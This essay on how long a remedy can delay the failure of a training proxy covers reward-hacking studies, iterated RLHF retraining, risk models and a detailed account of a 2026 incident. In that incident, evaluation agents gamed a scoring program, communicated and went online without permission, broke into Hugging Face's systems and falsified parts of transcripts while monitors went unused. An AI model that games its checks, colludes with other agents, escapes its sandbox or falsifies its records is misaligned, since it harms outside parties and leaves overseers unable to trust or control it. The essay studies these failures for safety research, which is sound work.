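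In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three models from the Qwen family trained on tasks where they could cheat by overriding the program that checked their answers. They were then tested on HumanEval, a separate programming test, where they cheated differently, by writing the expected results of visible tests into their programs. Qwen3-8B cheated on HumanEval 3% of the time after fine-tuning on synthetic examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. The paper interprets this as a general tendency to exploit scores, though both sets of tasks involve programming and the models are small.

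*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that character training, which teaches a model to hold to certain rules or values, did not prevent reward hacking. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and two versions with character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on values. They trained all three with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that were open to cheating, then tested them on new tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

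If cheating spreads to other tasks, fixing the score a model first exploited may not stop it. But the spread also gives people a better chance of noticing, because cheating on tasks they can check is evidence that the model may also cheat on tasks they can't. Developers lose this evidence if they treat minor cheating as a nuisance and train away only the visible cases.

### Retraining the proxy

Developers may be able to postpone the proxy's failure again by retraining the proxy on the optimized model's latest outputs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this roughly once a week. Crowdworkers compared answers from the latest models. The researchers mixed these comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture and used those to train new language models.

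They also checked that the benefit came from fresh judgements and not just from more of them. One language model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early answers. Another learned from an equally large set, two thirds of which covered answers from later, improved systems. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

Crowdworkers' judgements got harder to predict as the answers improved. The latest reward model agreed with them on 74% of comparisons between early answers, 70% of those between answers that an earlier reward model had helped select, and 67% of those between answers from the weekly cycle. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model's advantage over guessing shrank by almost a third. Bai and colleagues saw the decline as a sign that the answers were getting better and the differences between them smaller. The decline also means that the reward model is a less reliable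 guide just where further optimization depends on it.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how the benefit changes from one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to the next. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model through four rounds, using reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters as proxies and one of 7 billion as the gold judge. Each round added new comparisons of answers to 1,000 instructions.

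In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances if each round restarted from the original language model. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method tested.

The shrinking gains are partly good news, because a proxy that closely matches the gold judge has less left to improve. But retraining only delayed the divergence between the two sets of scores. In every round, they diverged again after the language model had moved far enough from the answers in the proxy's training data.

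How much time repeated retraining adds depends on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose the first retraining delays failure by 12 months and each later one by half as much as the one before. The total delay can then never exceed 24 months, however many rounds follow. If every round instead adds 12 months, five rounds add five years. Four rounds with small models can't show which pattern larger systems would follow, and Wolf and colleagues measured scores, not months.

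The experiments show how to keep a failure reversible. The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original language model every time. When the researchers continued from the latest model, better proxies didn't repair it, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Blending the latest model with its own starting point improved the average but didn't fix the worst runs. Developers who want to be able to recover should therefore keep a copy of the model from before heavy optimization, though going back to it loses some of the gains.

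Retraining also needs someone to judge the new answers. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to do this, and they can miss the same flaw every week. Wolf and colleagues used a gold judge that was correct by definition, so real retraining may achieve less than theirs did.

Newer methods need less human input. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to the old comparisons that best represent what the language model now writes, and reports better final results than standard training without collecting new data. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model itself sorts the language model's current answers into better and worse, drops the unclear cases and learns from the rest. In *Cooper*, updating the reward model alongside the language model avoided the collapse at step 120, and training ended with 58% accuracy.

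These methods could make retraining easy enough to do constantly. But old comparisons contain little information about kinds of answers that nobody has judged, and a reward model that overrates lists will include lists among its good examples. Retraining without new outside judgements can therefore keep a proxy up to date with the language model but leave its shared errors in place.

### The Hugging Face incident

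In July 2026, AI agents pursuing a test score broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

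Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway, and METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how that program worked. They already had answers that it would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that it also checked how they had obtained them. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the effort did not improve their scores. The agents were optimizing for what they believed the proxy to be, so even a thorough study of the real scoring program would not have predicted their behavior.

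The first sign was harmless. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete without internet access, and it left a file in a shared service while looking for a way around the problem, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. More serious signs followed, as OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe:

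| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The people who led the July 5 security response didn't learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity made the shared service fail | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its evaluations |
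| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents |
| July 19 | An alert reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and made the connection the next day |

The agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, two weeks after the alert of June 27 and eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be canceled and learned that they already had been.

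OpenAI later searched its records and found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and sent one another unauthorized messages. Axios reports that training had rewarded some of this misbehavior. At least part of the onset was therefore gradual, and measuring how often agents did this during training could have given a warning.

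OpenAI had programs that monitored its models' written reasoning for misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and the warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

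Future monitors may also have weaker evidence. OpenAI has said that written reasoning became a less reliable signal in GPT-6 Astra, a later model. METR found that agents in the July incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An alarm that depends on the agents' own records needs a second source of evidence that the agents can't alter.

OpenAI isolated the main model's weights, delayed some training and moved staff to security and alignment. It reports that the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. But the agents had downloaded private code from Hugging Face, and regaining control of the systems doesn't undo that. People survived this failure easily and could repair most of the damage, but that is little evidence of what would happen if agents tried to keep control.

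METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They didn't study the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigations into whether such behavior emerges suddenly and whether a developer's fixes address its causes. Those findings would help show whether the next failure is likely to come with as much warning.

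### Learning by iteration

Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he describes each model in the steady sequence of new ones as a chance to learn. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, goes further and considers alignment much easier than expected because people can fail many times and still recover. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

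Researchers can also produce some failures on purpose. They train *model organisms*, small models with a known form of misbehavior, and test remedies on them. This gives them practice before a dangerous system has the same problem, much as Shah hoped people would learn from limited failures. It works only for problems that someone has thought to create.

Wentworth considers the other possibility in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He agrees that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works in most technical fields, and he thinks people would probably survive if it worked for alignment too. He therefore wants research to focus on cases where it doesn't work. The best-known examples are a sudden jump in capabilities and deliberate deception by an AI, but he argues that iteration can fail without either.

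One of Wentworth's examples is a software company that pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The programmers fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while customers' problems go unnoticed. He thinks training on human feedback works the same way, because it favors whatever the human judges overlook, even in weak systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone.

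Suppose a system has 90 flaws that reviewers can see and 10 that they can't. If each round of repairs removes 80% of the remaining visible flaws, fewer than one of them would be left after three rounds. The repairs would have done real good by removing nearly nine tenths of all the flaws, but reviewers would conclude that the system was almost perfect when all 10 hidden flaws remained.

People can also miss a problem because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator and getting one that works perfectly. Nobody asks whether the design is easy to turn into a bomb, so they don't find out until the plans have spread widely. Other problems take too long to appear. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test could have shown what decades of use would do to people. A proxy that fails this way could look sound throughout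 the delay.

Wentworth considers the objection that organizations have always given people reasons to hide problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that twentieth-century technology made it hard to destroy humanity by mistake. His reply is a reason for caution about much more powerful systems, but it also implies that iteration has been good enough at lower levels of capability, where a delaying remedy works.

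His argument is about where research is most needed and doesn't establish how likely iteration is to fail. Leike doesn't claim that past success will continue. He told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. The two views conflict less than they seem to, and both leave open how long the easy period will last. Bowkis and colleagues also observe that iteration works less well in psychology than in physics, because psychological hypotheses are harder to verify.

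The Hugging Face incident offers some support to both sides. OpenAI survived the failure, studied it and changed its training and monitoring, as Leike's view would predict. But the company had seen the behavior in May without recognizing what it meant, had partly rewarded it in training, and had repaired a symptom in early July, before the attack. Developers can therefore miss early signs even without being deceived or facing a sudden jump in capability. Better procedures can correct that kind of mistake, but they would help much less with a flaw that left no visible sign.

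Developers could test how well iteration is working by comparing independent searches for flaws. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 30 are probably about half of all the flaws, for a total of about 60. Together the teams found 50, so both probably missed about 10. If the teams tend to miss the same flaws, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The comparison therefore works best when the second team comes from outside the company and uses different methods.

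## Deciding whether a delay is long enough

Cryptographers have a rule for deciding when to replace a protection that will eventually fail. Attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once a large quantum computer lets them break the cipher. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems meant to keep data secret for a long time need new ciphers soonest. *Mosca's inequality* adds X, the number of years the data must stay secret, to Y, the number of years it takes to change the system. The data are at risk if the sum exceeds Z, the number of years until attackers can break the cipher:

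X + Y > Z.

Suppose a hospital needs five years to change its ciphers, and its records must stay secret for ten. Records it sends just before the change must stay secret until year 15, so a quantum computer that arrives before then will expose them.

For a delaying remedy, the corresponding rule is

time to find + time to check + time to adopt a better method < bought time.

This form assumes that the proxy would fail today without the remedy. If it would last another six months anyway, developers can add six months to the right-hand side. If it would outlast the whole wait, they don't need the remedy.

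Slow adoption can use up a delay even when a solution already exists. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) applies Mosca's rule to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum, which could switch to replacement methods standardized in 2024. If they start in 2026, they finish around 2029 to 2031, well before a quantum computer that arrives in 2035. In the simulations, they switched too late only when years of disagreement delayed the start until about 2033 and the quantum computer came early. AI companies could lose time in the same way if they had a better alignment method but couldn't agree to bear its cost.

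### When nobody knows the dates

Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, objects that Mosca's inequality gives a yes or no answer based on a single guess at Z. In a 2025 survey, 26 experts put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. Shaw fits one curve to the higher figures and another to the lower ones, which gives median arrival times of 10.2 and 14.8 years. If X + Y is 12 years, the data are at risk by the first estimate and safe by the second. The same curves put the chance of arrival within those 12 years at 58% and 37%, which is more useful than either verdict.

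*GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, uses a threshold instead of a yes or no answer. The data's owner changes ciphers once a code-breaking computer is likely enough, given the cost of changing and how long the data must stay secret. Any fixed deadline therefore implies a tolerance for risk. A single date for replacing every AI proxy would do the same, even though the tolerable risk depends on how much harm each system's failure would do.

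The simplest way to include uncertainty is to treat the solution and the failure as racing each other at constant rates. Suppose a solution, meaning a better method that is already in use, arrives at rate λ a year, and the proxy fails at rate μ a year. A rate of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. The chance that the solution comes first is

λ/(λ + μ).

Now suppose a remedy makes failure impossible for the first D years. The chance that no solution arrives in that time is e^(−λD), and if none does, the original race begins. The proxy therefore fails first with probability e^(−λD) μ/(λ + μ), and the chance that the solution comes first rises to

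1 − e^(−λD) μ/(λ + μ).

With μ at 0.5, so that an unprotected proxy lasts two years on average, a two-year delay has these effects:

| Solutions per year (λ) | Average wait | Chance without delay | Chance with two-year delay | Delay needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 2% | 4% | 228 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 17% | 32% | 21 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 50% | 82% | 3.2 years |

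These rates are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but they show where the two camps disagree. The delay multiplies the chance of failure by e^(−λD), whatever μ is, so it prevents 63% of failures at λ = 0.5 and 2% at λ = 0.01. Two people could agree on every experiment about the remedy and still put the chance of success at 82% and 4%, because one expects a solution in a couple of years and the other in a century.

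They may also disagree about D. A critic could accept that λ is 0.5 but expect a strong optimizer to find a way around the remedy at once. D would then be zero, and the chance of success would stay at 50%. Someone who thinks there is a 40% probability that D is zero should put the overall chance of success at 69%.

A delay adds little when solutions come very slowly or very quickly. At λ = 5, the chance of success is already 91% without the remedy. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly models how long to wait before launching an AI far more capable than people. The longest waits are worthwhile at intermediate rates of safety progress, because a long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast and achieves little when it is very slow.

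### The shortest time a solution could take

With constant rates, a solution is as likely next week as in any later week, which is unrealistic if researchers need a fixed time to check and adopt it. That time must be subtracted from the delay. If λ is the rate of discovery alone, and checking and adoption take a year, a two-year delay counts as a one-year delay in the formula. At λ = 0.5, this lowers the chance of success from 82% to 70%.

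Safety research may have a minimum duration. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates software engineering and one that surpasses top experts at nearly all mental work. In the model, developers have to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and finish no more than a year late. Safety research lowers the risk from every later system, but without it, the risk from the last system would be about 57 times the ceiling. Even if developers spent all their computing power on safety research, they would need at least 17.2 months to bring that risk down to the ceiling.

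Developers have 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for the permitted delay, so the plan may be feasible. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum learning time exceeds 34 months, and no schedule can meet both limits. His figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. Even if they are wrong, a delay shorter than the minimum learning time can't be enough, however well developers use it.

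Gan also shows how slower development can backfire. Each month that people use a dangerous system carries some risk, so slowing down adds risk unless research produces protection in return. In his example, a rule that cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

### When AI speeds up both sides

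AI help could raise λ, but it could also help developers optimize faster. Suppose λ starts at 0.1, so that a two-year delay gives a 32% chance of success. If AI only doubles the rate of solutions, the chance rises to 52%. If it only doubles the pace of optimization, μ doubles and developers use up the remedy's allowance in one year, so the chance falls to 18%. If it doubles both, the chance stays at exactly 32%, because developers have half as long to find a solution but find solutions twice as fast.

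Gan's model gives only limited support to the idea that a rising λ favors saving a delay until AI can help most. A 12-month pause that redirects the freed computing power to safety research does the most good at the very start, when it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting is noticeably better only if both stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned early stops applying to later systems. The best time to start is then about nine months in, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Different assumptions could make waiting more valuable, but a developer who postpones a pause needs a reason to expect changes at least this large.

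### Renewing the delay

If developers renew a short delay many times while waiting for a slow solution, every renewal has to hold. If each holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all ten of ten renewals hold only 35% of the time. For a 90% chance that all ten hold, each must hold with a probability of about 99%.

A solution may arrive before they need the tenth renewal. Suppose each successful renewal delays failure by a year, and the proxy fails the first time a renewal does. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, a solution comes before failure 46% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 78% at λ = 0.5.

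Early success can make the later odds look better than they are. A developer whose first renewal had a 99% chance of holding might expect a 90% chance of getting through ten. But if the chance of failure grows by one percentage point each time, from 1% to 10%, the chance of getting through all ten is only 57%. Carlsmith similarly argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next stage is safe, so spare time at one stage doesn't help much if the next goes by too fast.

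### Conditions for relying on a delay

A delay is long enough to rely on if all of these conditions hold:

- Developers have tested the remedy, using an outside measure of quality, at the highest optimization pressure they will apply before the delay ends.
- Something limits the growth of that pressure, such as a fixed compute budget or a rule that also binds competitors.
- The trained system can't tamper with the scoring process and isn't searching for its flaws.
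- Researchers will probably find, check and adopt a better method before the proxy fails, even on cautious estimates of both dates.
- People can check the better method without relying on the proxy it will replace.
- Someone will notice a failure in time to undo it.

Developers can sometimes do without one of these. If failures do little harm and are easy to undo, developers can keep renewing the delay and may never need a better method. They need far more certainty about everything else on the list if nobody can undo a failure.

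### A consumer assistant

If a company trains a chatbot against a reward model and retrains the reward model every week, delaying failure is enough, provided that staff notice failures and can reverse them. If one retraining in ten goes wrong, the company has about five bad weeks a year. If staff spot each failure within a week and restore the last good version, the chatbot works properly about 90% of the time. The chance of ten good weeks in a row is only 35%, but that hardly matters because staff can undo each failure before the next week begins.

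The computation needed for retraining may matter more. If the company keeps all the old comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues did in their best runs, the computation for each retraining grows in proportion to the number of rounds. After two years of weekly retraining, the company would be using about a hundred times as much data as in the first week. It could instead train on a sample, which in the same experiments gave somewhat lower scores but still did much better than a single round.

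The answer changes if users and reviewers can't see the harm. Users might enjoy flattering advice that slowly makes their decisions worse, and paid reviewers might like it too. Weekly retraining would then preserve the problem. The company would have to follow users for months to detect the harm, and until then it couldn't assume that failures were small. It would also need to reassess the delay before letting the chatbot do riskier work, such as moving customers' money.

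### An AI trained to do alignment research

In the second case, a company uses a proxy, such as reviewers' approval, to train AI systems to do alignment research. Delaying the proxy's failure gives these systems longer to work, but whether the delay is long enough depends mainly on whether people can trust what they produce.

The race formula has to change because reviewers may accept an unsound solution and stop looking. Suppose they accept proposed solutions at a rate of 0.5 a year and stop at the first. With a two-year delay, they have an 82% chance of accepting one before the proxy fails. If two thirds of accepted solutions are sound, the chance of accepting a sound one in time is 54%. If training has taught the AI to persuade reviewers and only one in six accepted solutions is sound, that chance is 14%.

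Human researchers working alone at a rate of 0.1 would have a 32% chance of success if their solutions were always sound. AI help that makes research five times as fast therefore improves the odds only if more than 39% of the accepted solutions are sound. Human solutions can be unsound too, so more generally, an accepted AI solution must be more than 39% as likely to be sound as a human one. No experiment has measured either probability. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both agent-written papers, but those agents hadn't been trained to fool them.

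A delay is enough here for research that people can check by other means, such as a proof or a fix that works on new tests. It isn't enough for an argument that the next system will be safe if the main evidence is that reviewers found the argument convincing. A longer delay would help only if people spent the extra time on independent checks. If only one solution in six is sound, giving the same reviewers more time could never raise the chance of real success above 17%.

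### A system whose first failure is final

The third case is a system so capable that people couldn't recover from its first serious failure. A two-year delay is far too short. With μ still at 0.5, a 99% chance that the solution comes first requires a delay of almost eight years at λ = 0.5 and about 44 years at λ = 0.1. But the deciding check is whether a strong optimizer voids the delay. Nobody can test the remedy on the system itself without risking the failure, and tests on weaker systems don't show what a stronger one would find. For planning, the reliable part of D is therefore zero, and developers should have the better method before they build the system.

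The remedy may still be worth having if someone is going to build the system anyway. At λ = 0.5, a delay that works cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 18%. That would be very valuable, even though most people would find an 18% chance of an irreversible disaster much too high to call the delay long enough.

Bostrom's argument implies that people should sometimes accept even worse odds, because people also die while waiting. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and aging. Launching it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below about 97%. When he includes the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is usually still less than ten years.

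This calculation counts only people alive today. Bostrom notes that in earlier work, which also counted future generations, even very long delays could be best if they lowered the risk of extinction. The formula for the race can't settle this dispute, because it gives only the chance that a solution comes in time, and people have to decide what chance is good enough.

### Common mistakes

**Counting an untested delay.** The earlier ensemble's 1.9-year delay assumes that it keeps working as the search budget rises from 100 answers to about 2,150. If developers have tested it with only 500 answers, a fivefold increase, they have evidence for one year of delay. The remaining 11 months are a forecast based on the guarantee's assumptions. At λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, counting only the tested year lowers the chance of success from 31% to 25%.

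Developers can overestimate a delay by counting the same time twice. If they slow the growth of optimization enough to double the ensemble's 1.9 years, the new total already includes the slowdown's effect, so they shouldn't add another two years for it. Similarly, two remedies that each postpone the same flaw by a year may together postpone it by little more than a year.

The same mistake affects probabilities. Suppose human researchers have a 30% chance of finding a solution within the bought time, and a separate AI project has a 40% chance. If the two efforts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. Adding the two chances gives 70% because it counts twice the 12% of cases in which both succeed. If the efforts depend on the same idea, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as low as 40%. Shaw makes the same correction for stolen data, where an ordinary thief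 and a quantum computer may get the same records.

A delay may be too short if developers respond by training harder, because making optimization safer also makes it more attractive. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) warns that selfish developers may accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the overall risk.

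Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies, each of which gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan assumes that racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, and calculates that a common rule in their joint interest would stretch it to 69 months. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and risk falls much less than under the common rule. These figures are again illustrative and depend heavily on how much the companies value winning.

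Growing computing power also reduces the effect of restraint. In Gan's model, companies that halve the share of their computing power devoted to capability research delay the end of the period by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1, because their total computing power keeps doubling every six months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Anyone who counts on slower growth to lengthen a delay therefore needs a limit on the amount of optimization that also covers competitors.
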